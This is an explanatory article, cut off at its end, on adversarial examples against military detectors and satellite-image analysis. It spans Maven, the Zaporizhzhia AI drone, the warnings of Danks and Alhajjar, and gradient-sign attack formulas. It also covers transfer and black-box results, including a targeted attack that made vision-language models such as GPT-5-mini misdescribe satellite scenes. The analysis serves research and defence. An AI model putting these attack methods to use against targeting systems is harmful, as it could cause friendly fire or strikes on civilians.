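# Adversarial examples in autonomous weapons and satellite image analysis: how friendly targets are misidentified and why the conditions are hard to predict

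## Machine vision in weapons and imagery analysis, and the warning about its errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Most of the well-known cases are images. Changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, or putting a few strips of tape on a road sign, can make a program mislabel something it previously labelled correctly, sometimes with high confidence. Similar programs now search satellite pictures for military equipment and, in a few experimental weapons, pick the object to hit. A wrong label could lead to an attack on friendly troops or civilians, or to an intelligence report of tanks where there are none.

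Vision programs also make mistakes when no opponent is trying to fool them. Snow, dust, an odd camera angle or a type of truck absent from the training pictures may be enough, because the scene then differs from what the model learned on. Engineered errors depend on an opponent with the means and a reason to cause them, so evidence that one kind of error happens is a poor guide to how often the other does.

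### From the sensor to a decision

An overhead picture of a vehicle on a road may come from an ordinary camera on a drone or satellite. At night or under cloud, it may come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes gathered as the aircraft or satellite moves. In both cases, the computer receives a grid of numbers, from which a model has to identify what is on the road.

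The simplest way to do this is with a classifier, which assigns one label, such as "truck", to the whole image. A single label is of little use for a satellite picture that covers a town. Military work mostly needs a detector, a model that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and gives it a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The output for the road might be a box around the vehicle, the label "tank" and the score 0.87.

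The detector learns this from examples. People draw and label boxes on many pictures, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it produces roughly the same boxes and labels. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, told The Cipher Brief that collected data is then run through the models to produce detections, a process called inference. He judged the agency's year by how fast it ran inference, and said that latency, or delay, had improved by 80 percent.

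The software then discards any detection that scores below a threshold. If the operators set it at 0.5, the software keeps the tank with a score of 0.87 and discards a second "tank" with a score of 0.41. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed objects. The score looks like a probability, but a detector's design doesn't guarantee that boxes scored 0.87 are right 87 times in 100, especially on pictures unlike those in training.

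The system around the detector determines how the surviving box is used. In an autonomous weapon, the box can trigger an attack. According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The weapon compares its sensor data with a stored target profile, and no one checks the box before the weapon strikes. Other weapons use the same kind of detector to track or recommend targets, but an operator decides whether to fire.

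In imagery analysis, a human analyst receives the bounding box as an alert in a queue or a symbol on a map. At first, a wrong label takes up some of the analyst's attention. If the analyst accepts it, it can end up in a report and then on a target list. A missed object is harder to correct, because no alert prompts the analyst to look at the image.

### What is in use in 2026

Maven is the American military's program for finding objects in imagery by machine. According to Defense One (2025), it began in 2017 as a small trial for Air Force special operations and grew considerably after NGA took it over. NGA says Maven's models automatically detect and identify objects in still imagery and video. According to the agency's public page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. The page also lists accuracy that meets or exceeds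 human performance among the goals Maven has helped with, but this claim means little without knowing which images were used in the tests.

Soldiers and commanders mostly see these detections in the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that lays information over a digital map. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses it. A second Bloomberg report (2026) describes its wide use in operations against Iran. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a program of record, which gives it a protected line in the budget. Tom's Hardware adds that the memo moved oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer. By September the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing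 data, according to the AI chief quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

Stanley, who heads the AI office, told an audience that the military could now identify a target, work out a course of action and act on the target "all from one system" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Software that only analyses intelligence is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, but when consolidation puts detection and the order to strike in the same system, a mistaken detection passes through fewer offices before someone acts on it.

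The most discussed case of a weapon picking its own target is from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In August, after an investigation, the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to the newspaper, operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and on the final approach it chose its own target there, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and blew up beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

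The hardware is the best-supported part of the account in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation. Drones of this type that struck Zaporizhzhia carried cameras and a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Reporters saw two that had failed to explode and photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made the part. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

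The account of the computer's contents relies on Ukrainian officials and experts. They said that the module was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. They also said that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

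The claim that the drone selected a target by itself is an inference from this evidence. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* that missing antennas alone would not establish it, since a drone can also fly a preprogrammed route. The code is better evidence, though it shows only what the drone was able to do, not what it did in its last seconds. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone targeted autonomously. In Rzeczpospolita's version, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider gives the same judgement without the "if".

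Her claim covers only civilians and only Russian drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said that its autonomous drones had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. It said ten quadcopters had flown towards the front line with instructions to destroy whatever they met. The account rests on the manufacturer's word, and the journal adds "if true". Both armies are testing such weapons, but according to Meduza, machine vision has so far been used on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator has already chosen.

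The Zaporizhzhia drone flew into a building on the way to the kind of object it had apparently learned to attack. The case is good evidence that somebody is fielding the whole chain, from camera to attack, on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It is not evidence about adversarial examples, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the drone mistook one object for another or that anybody tried to fool it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that the system had trained in virtual reality. This is relevant to ordinary errors, since real scenes may differ from simulated ones in ways the system's makers did not foresee.

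### Engineered errors and ordinary ones

Researchers call such a gap between a model's training images and the images it processes in use a distribution shift. It is the usual explanation for errors that nobody caused deliberately. The patterns the model learned worked on the training images but no longer fit the changed scene.

An attacker can engineer an error by changing the model's original input, and this change is called a perturbation. It may consist of tiny adjustments to the pixels, which require access to the image file or data link somewhere between the sensor and the model. An attacker who can alter only the scene is more likely to use an adversarial patch, a visible printed or painted pattern computed to mislead a model when it appears in the camera's view.

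A targeted attack aims to produce one chosen wrong label. Making a detector report a friendly supply truck as an enemy rocket launcher is a narrower and generally harder task than making it miss the truck or call it anything except a truck. An enemy who wants to hide tanks only needs to prevent the correct label, but one who wants to cause friendly fire needs a particular false label in a particular place.

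In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes to an image will alter the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to send it images and observe its outputs. An attacker without even that access can build a substitute model, compute the attack on it, and hope that the attack also works on the real one. Much of the military argument depends on this kind of success, known as transfer, because armies keep their detectors from the enemy.

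Nobody can tell from a wrong label alone whether an opponent caused the error. A false "tank" label looks the same on screen whether an opponent painted a roof to cause the misidentification or the model had not been trained on images of such roofs in winter.

### The warning

David Danks, then head of the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the version of the warning that others would repeat. He wrote it for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, as part of a project on AI and international stability at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's notice, *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems*, is dated 26 February 2020.

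Danks starts from laboratory results, including one in which pixel-level changes led an image classifier to label a turtle as a rifle. He writes that the exact conditions for such attacks are "typically quite unintuitive for humans". A person looking at a scene has no feeling for which marks will affect the model's output, so it is difficult to predict when and where an attack could occur. He adds that even with a good estimate of the likelihood of an attack, one may not be able to predict how the system will respond. It might fail to detect an altered truck, or it might label the truck as a launcher, and commanders would have to prepare for those two failures in quite different ways.

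Danks concludes that even overall assessments of reliability become difficult. If a detector is right on 95 of 100 test pictures, that figure is a fair guide to its performance on similar pictures, but an opponent will look for pictures on which it fails. The unpredictability Danks describes is therefore a problem for the army that uses the model, while an attacker who has computed a perturbation and tested it may know fairly well what to expect.

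Danks argues that the work these attacks require makes them unlikely in civilian life but not in war. Someone must place the tape carefully and calculate the pixel changes, which will not happen by accident. A military enemy has the time, energy and ability to do it. He also observes that armies most want to send machines into areas the enemy holds, because those are the most dangerous for soldiers, and there the enemy has the most control over what the cameras see. This is a sound reason to expect attempts, but they might not succeed. The research organisation RAND cites an earlier review that found many of the threat models in this field unrealistic or contrived.

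He also responds to the objection that deception in war is nothing new, since armies have always used decoys and camouflage. He replies that no ordinary deception would make a human intelligence officer see a turtle as a rifle. Experience with old tricks may not help an army much in recognising the new ones. He stresses the danger to intelligence and surveillance more than to the weapon's own decision, because he expects people who supervise a system to notice absurd errors, and nobody can check every image that a surveillance system processes.

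Game-playing programs fail when someone slightly alters the rules. This is a distribution shift, and nobody has to compute an adversarial input to cause it, but he counts it among the attacks. The mistake is small, but it shows how easily evidence about ordinary errors can end up in an argument about engineered ones.

Elie Alhajjar, a mathematician at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, repeated the warning for military readers in two closely related articles. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, published *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, which is undated. NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre published *Adversarial Machine Learning* in June 2022. Both articles repeat the passage on unintuitive conditions and unpredictable responses almost word for word, and Alhajjar (2022) credits Danks for it in a note. On this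 point, the three texts therefore present one argument, which Alhajjar endorses but does not test.

Some of his additions are technical. He explains that the designers of machine learning methods did not have intelligent opponents in mind, and that transfer lets an attacker without access to a model come close to a white-box attack. He also supplied the scenarios that make the warning forceful. The version that AFCEA published describes two hypothetical errors, in which an autonomous weapon misidentifies friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones and a system misinterprets satellite images of students in a schoolyard as moving tanks. The NATO version includes the friendly vehicles but not the schoolyard. It calls examples of such dangers in defence "abundant", but qualifies all its battlefield cases with the word "might".

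These scenarios are hypothetical, and neither article cites a case in which one occurred. Nor does an earlier article in War on the Rocks, from November 2019, which said that deceiving a decision-support system could cause friendly fire or send troops into an ambush. The closest Alhajjar comes to evidence is an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers made a classifier label machine guns as a helicopter. He notes that a weapon trained to respond to such guns might then not fire. That error would also be dangerous, but to different people than those at risk of being misidentified as targets.

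Alhajjar also does not say who altered the friendly vehicles or the schoolyard pictures in the two best-known scenes, what the attacker knew about the model, or why an enemy would want that particular label. The motive is easy to guess for friendly vehicles but harder for a schoolyard, and a detector trained on too few schoolyards could make the same mistake without an attack.

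## How a computed change to an image changes the label

The warning depends on an enemy being able to calculate a change to an image that will alter its label. Researchers have known how to do this since 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect and introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The calculation is fairly simple for anyone who has the model.

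One would expect a change too small to alter what a picture shows to leave the label alone as well. To test this, they took a picture $x$, chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that made the classifier $f$ output it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The quantity $\|r\|_2$ is the size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps each of the picture's $m$ values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). An exact solution is hard to find, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's error with respect to the wrong label, and varied the weighting until the label changed.

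The search succeeded for every picture on every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, they changed the label of randomly chosen pictures to "ostrich" by altering the pixel values by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, often called a grey level, so the average change was less than two levels.

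### The gradient of the loss

Faster methods soon followed. They use the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given label. A common choice is the cross-entropy, $J = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$ for picture $x$. For example, if the probability of "truck" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss for that label rises from about 0.11 to about 2.30.

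During training, a program calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if it slightly increased each of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for many labelled pictures.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so this gradient has 150,528 entries. An entry of +0.02 means a small increase in the corresponding value raises the loss by about 0.02 times the increase, and a negative entry means a small decrease would raise it. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the gradients in training, computes all the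 entries in one pass back through the network, so the attacker doesn't have to test the values one by one.

### A single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into a one-step attack, which they called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to any one value, then moves every value by exactly that amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry:

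$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Since $y$ is the correct label, the step raises the loss for that label and makes it less likely. The method ignores the size of the gradient's entries because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Even a pixel with little influence can change by the full limit without reducing how much the others can change.

This version is untargeted, so any wrong label will do. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label $t$ in place of the correct one and steps the other way, to lower the loss for $t$:

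$$\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues first measured the untargeted attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier without hidden layers mislabelled 99.9 percent of the altered digits. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4 percent. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 percent, so a confidence threshold like the one that filters a detector's boxes would have stopped few of them.

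A change of 0.25 is visible, though people can still read the digits easily. For photographs, the limit can be far smaller. The same researchers changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier for photographs, gave to one picture with a limit no bigger than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports an error rate under the one-step attack of around 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for limits from 2 to 32 grey levels. Making the limit sixteen times larger thus made little difference. This is plausible because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the original picture and gives little information about the effect of a long step.

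### How small changes add up

A linear model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products to get a single score, $w^\top x$. Suppose that a positive score means "launcher" and a negative one means "truck". A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. An attacker who wants "launcher" raises every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount, so that each change pushes the score up. If the picture has $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, the total is

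$$\Delta = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

Take a picture with 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.001 and a limit of 2 grey levels, which is 2/255 on the scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 1.18$$

On average, each value contributes less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, but the computed ones all push in the same direction.

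Whether an increase of 1.18 flips the label depends on the starting score. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a truck with a score of −0.5 has a 38 percent probability of being a launcher. The attack raises the score to 0.68 and the probability to 66 percent, so the label flips. A truck with a score of −3 goes from 5 percent to 14 percent, and its label stays "truck". The attacker would need a change of about 6 grey levels to flip that label.

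Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of the original pictures and 99 percent of the altered ones. For a linear model, no perturbation within the limit does more damage than the one this method produces. Even so, they observed that a person looking at the perturbation would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

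Many neural networks are linear only in pieces. The output follows one set of effective weights for a small region of similar images and another set in the next region. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear that their vulnerability can be explained by many small pixel changes adding up to a large change in the output. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this argument directly. If it were right, an image and its altered version should lie in the same linear region. They lay in different regions, and the slope of the network's output changed more often along the computed direction than along a random one.

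The sum therefore illustrates how thousands of tiny changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of real networks, and 1.18 is not an estimate for any actual detector. Researchers have measured the attack's success directly, and those measurements hold whichever explanation is right.

### Repeated steps and chosen labels

Since the gradient changes along the way, an attacker gets better results from many small steps, computing the gradient afresh after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this repeated form. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, write it out as follows, with $X$ for the original picture and $\alpha$ for the size of a step:

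$$X_0 = X, \qquad X_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X_N + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{true}))\}$$

The clipping keeps the total change within the limit. For each value, it is defined as

$$\text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X'\} = \min\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

If a pixel value starts at 120 and the limit is 8 grey levels, it must stay between 112 and 128. If a step takes it to 131, clipping returns it to 128. A value that starts at 252 can only rise to 255, the brightest value the file can store. Lu and colleagues used 20 steps of 10 grey levels each, which without clipping could have moved a value by 200 levels.

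The repeated attack also has a targeted version, in which each step raises the probability of the desired label $t$:

$$X_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X_N + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_X \log p(t \mid X_N))\}$$

With cross-entropy as the loss, this is the same as stepping in the direction that lowers the loss for $t$. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for each picture. They wanted mistakes such as a dog labelled as an airplane, which are more interesting than those an untargeted attack produces.

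To cause friendly fire, an attacker would need the targeted version, with "enemy vehicle" as the target label $t$. Against an object detector, the attacker does the same calculation with a loss that also covers the bounding boxes and their confidence scores, and so can aim to suppress a box or change its label.

### When the attacker cannot see the model

All of these formulas use the gradient, which depends on the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have the weights usually computes the change on a substitute model and relies on it transferring to the target model.

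Szegedy and colleagues found the first evidence that adversarial examples computed for one model can also fool another, though the effect varied widely. They trained six small models on handwritten digits, computed adversarial examples for each, and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2 to 87.1 percent. The highest rate occurred between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. In the opposite direction, the rate was 11.7 percent, hardly more than the 10 percent of training pictures that the tested classifier got wrong anyway.

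The size of the perturbations probably accounts for part of this difference. Those that transferred well averaged 0.1, while those that transferred badly averaged 0.062 and were close to the smallest changes that would fool the model used to compute them. An attacker who is counting on transfer has good reason to make larger changes, although they are more visible.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because different models trained for the same task learn similar weights. A perturbation will harm a second model as long as it points roughly the same way as that model's gradient and is large enough. They tested this by computing adversarial examples on a deep network and showing them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 54.3 percent when the second model was a very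 different, strongly non-linear type of network. They acknowledged that similar weights don't explain every shared mistake. Still, the agreement suggests that targeted errors may transfer as well as untargeted ones.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND tested how much secrecy protects a network by giving a simulated attacker different amounts of information. Their study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of about 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as cars, trucks, ships and dogs, each only 32 × 32 pixels. Their network labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it with the one-step method, and when the attacker lacked the network's weights, they trained a substitute model to supply the gradient.

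| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model, including all its weights | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture (the arrangement of layers) | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. The white-box attack lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, and full secrecy reduced that loss by only 10 points. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its weights and training data, because an attacker needs more effort for each detail they lack. They add in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their test, and that the defender should weigh that advantage against the drawbacks of secrecy.

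These figures are weak evidence about military detectors because the model was very simple. In an endnote, the researchers describe a three-layer network, chosen because they had to train many of them, and acknowledge that publicly available models score much higher on the same pictures. The main text gives the network 64 hidden layers, which is hard to reconcile with the endnote. The researchers also suspect that the black-box attack did so well because the CIFAR-10 pictures are much alike, so the attacker's substitute closely resembled the target. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent.

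A detector trained on classified imagery from an army's own sensors might differ from an enemy's substitute model by much more than a blur. The experiment also counted any wrong label as a success, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker without access to the model could produce a particular wrong label. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment on the models the Pentagon uses.

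### Satellite images

In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) reported what they believed was the first study of adversarial examples on visible-light satellite images. They assumed an attacker on the ground and thought faint changes to a whole scene were implausible, since a single satellite picture can cover more than 11 kilometres. Instead, they made opaque squares 30 to 50 metres wide, computed a colour for each half-metre cell, and digitally pasted the squares into the centre of each picture.

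The target was a classifier that sorted scenes into 63 types of building and land use, and the researchers knew its weights. They tried to make it answer "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park". A satellite passes over the same place repeatedly, and in the meantime crops grow and the light changes, so one square had to work on a whole series of pictures. They therefore added up the loss over several of them:

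$$\min_r \sum_i J(t_i(x_i) \oplus t_i(r), \, \ell, \, \theta) + \text{penalties}$$

Here $x_i$ is the scene on the $i$-th pass, $t_i$ represents how the sensor records it on that pass, including the scale, and $\oplus$ means that the square $r$ replaces the part of the picture it covers. The penalties favour squares that resemble their surroundings. Gradient descent adjusts the colours of the cells, much as the repeated attack adjusts pixels. This took about ten minutes per square.

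Squares computed from a single picture produced the chosen label in 11.9 to 19.2 percent of cases, depending on their size. With four pictures, the rate rose to between 31.3 and 53.1 percent. Wrong labels of any kind were more common throughout, at 38.1 to 67.3 percent. Some of these errors may not be caused by the computed colours, because a large opaque square also hides whatever is under it.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Czaja and colleagues knew the model and used only pictures with little cloud, a high sun and a fairly steep view, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Even then, small differences between pictures could change the result. One square made the classifier call a helipad an office building, which wasn't the label they wanted, but it had no effect on the next, very similar picture of the same helipad.

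More recent work again uses faint changes across the whole picture, but no longer assumes that the attacker knows the model. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, July 2026) presents a targeted black-box attack on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In these models, an encoder first turns the picture into lists of numbers that the language part can use. The attacker can't see the encoder of a commercial model but can download others that do a similar job.

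Fu and colleagues used five encoders from the CLIP family, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. For each source picture $x$ they chose a target picture $x_t$ of a different kind of land. They then changed the source, step by step, until the encoders produced numbers for it that resembled those for the target:

$$\tilde{x}^k = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(\tilde{x}^{k-1} - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}_{ens}(\tilde{x}^{k-1}, x_t)))$$

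This is the repeated attack with a new loss, $\mathcal{L}_{ens}$, which is the mismatch between the two pictures averaged over the five encoders. The minus sign appears because the attacker wants to reduce this mismatch. Averaging helps the attack transfer to other models, since a change that works on five encoders is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The mismatch has two parts, one for the encoders' summary of the whole scene and one for the local details that most influence that summary.

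The researchers allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and ran 300 steps of one level each on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. They then asked six models that had not been used in the calculation to describe the altered pictures in one sentence. The attack worked least often on GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. It succeeded in 50.0 percent of cases when the source pictures came from one land-cover collection and the targets from another, and in 70.6 percent when the researchers swapped the collections. Without the attack, the rate was 0 percent. For the other five models, two of them built for satellite and aerial pictures, the attack's success rate ranged from 70.8 to 88.0 percent.

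The rates against GPT-5-mini are much higher than those of earlier methods that Fu and colleagues ran under the same limits, the best of which reached 29.6 and 39.4 percent. In the first setting, the full method reached 50.0 percent, while using the five encoders with only the summary of the whole scene reached 42.2 percent, so the local details added 7.8 percentage points.

An attack counted as a success if another language model compared the description of the altered picture with the description of the target and gave a similarity score above 0.5, which is a rather generous standard. The average score for GPT-5-mini was 0.50 in one setting and 0.61 in the other, compared with about 0.16 for unaltered pictures. In one published example, models described a residential area as a car park full of cars. This is a real error about the content of a scene, and the attacker chose it. But the image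 collections show types of land cover, and making a model describe houses as a car park is a different task from making a detector draw a box around one friendly truck and label it an enemy launcher.

An attacker may also prefer a change that people can see but have no reason to suspect. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) computed artificial cloud and haze for satellite and aerial pictures. They targeted a system that looks up text records related to a picture and gives them to a vision-language model before the model answers. They used an evolutionary search to adjust a handful of settings, such as cloud opacity and haze strength, keeping the better combinations and varying them, rather than following a gradient through every pixel.

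With one encoder, the computed clouds raised the share of 700 queries that returned weather records in the top five from 0.71 to 43.29 percent, compared with 5.57 percent for random clouds. The result depended heavily on the encoder. With another encoder, made for satellite and aerial images, the computed clouds reached only 8.57 percent. The attacker also needed a copy of the encoder to prepare the change. The worst direct result here is an answer that wrongly mentions fog, but the model receives the wrong records before it writes its answer, which then appears to have evidence behind it.

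### Access to the image file

Czaja and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all altered stored images rather than anything on the ground or in the air. To use GeoThreat's perturbations against an army, an attacker would need access to the image file. Zhang and colleagues point out that this generally means breaking into the opponent's network, and they excluded such digital attacks from their assessment of what is feasible in the field.

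They also note that an intruder with this access could do more destructive things. For example, the intruder could paste a picture of a real launcher into the file, which would fool a human analyst as well as the model. A faint perturbation leaves the truck looking like a truck, so an analyst who opens the picture has a good chance of catching the false label. But the picture shows no obvious sign of tampering, and an intruder who wants to stay in the network for months may value that more than a single convincing fake.

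But analysts also work with commercial and publicly posted images, which may not come through a protected network, and an opponent could alter one before publishing it. The perturbation would then have to still work after any resizing and compression applied before the image reached the model.

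## Why a network's weak points are hard to locate in advance

An army may be unable to give its analysts a list of its detector's weak points in advance, even though it has the detector's weights and can compute perturbations as well as any attacker could. Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on the fundamental mechanism behind these weak points. But each of the main explanations gives some reason to doubt that anyone could write such a list.

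### Random trials and nearby errors

A tester could look for weak points by adding random noise to pictures and counting the errors. Arithmetic on a linear model shows how badly this can fail. Take the model from the previous section and let all of its 150,528 weights have a size of exactly 0.001. A computed change of 2 grey levels per value moved the score by 1.18. Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by 2 grey levels. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

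$$\epsilon \, m \sqrt{n} = \frac{2}{255} \times 0.001 \times 388 \approx 0.003$$

A random change that is just as large at every pixel moves the score about 388 times less than the computed change does. For a truck with a score of −0.5 to be labeled a launcher, a random change would have to shift the score by 164 times the typical amount. The computed change flips the label every time, but no tester could run enough random trials to see a random change do it.

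Much stronger noise does cause errors, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out what those errors reveal. They used Gaussian noise, in which each value changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Suppose a flat boundary separates "truck" from "launcher". Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single number that follows the same bell curve. It exceeds 2.33σ in 1 percent of trials. If 1 percent of the noisy trucks come out as launchers, the boundary must therefore be 2.33σ away from the original picture. For any error rate $\mu$ below one half, the distance is

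$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a bell curve of width 1 below which a share $\mu$ of the outcomes falls. For 1 percent, it is about −2.33.

Although this formula doesn't include the number of pixels, the length of the noise depends on it and is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 388σ for 150,528 values. The nearest error is thus about 167 times closer to the original than the noisy pictures that revealed it. Reducing the model's error rate under noise from one in a hundred to one in a million would only move the boundary from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

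The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues measured several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1 percent of noisy copies wrong, then used a repeated gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary. In one example, the network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 from the original photograph, and the attack found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31 away.

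They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the classifier misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, at least half of those copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. The theorem covers only noisy pictures, so the evidence for clean pictures comes from the measurements. Together, the theorem and the measurements make adversarial examples much less surprising. A network that occasionally fails under heavy noise will usually also have errors very close to the clean picture, in directions that random noise almost never takes.

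Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, took the geometric explanation further by estimating how much of the space of all possible pictures a network assigns to one class. They counted every input to which the network gave that class a probability above 0.9. To sample such inputs, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They then measured in how many directions the samples varied. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$, their main measure is

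$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, this measure equals 3. For a standard ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier, it was more than 130,000 out of a maximum of 150,528. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so an attacker who starts with a picture of a truck needs only a small change to reach inputs that the network confidently classifies as something else. For one of the CLIP encoders, the family of models that the GeoThreat attack relied on, the measure was more than 135,000, and it was about the same when the researchers replaced the description of the class with a string of random letters.

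If this explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should have regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks for CIFAR-10, although the regions of even the most resistant networks measured about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real pictures. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the measured dimension partly reflects how close the region is. Every sample begins as random noise, and a fragile network needs only a tiny change to reach a probability of 0.9, so its samples stay almost as varied as the original noise. The argument that many dimensions cause short distances comes from a simplified model in which each region is an ellipsoid.

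### Patterns that people cannot see

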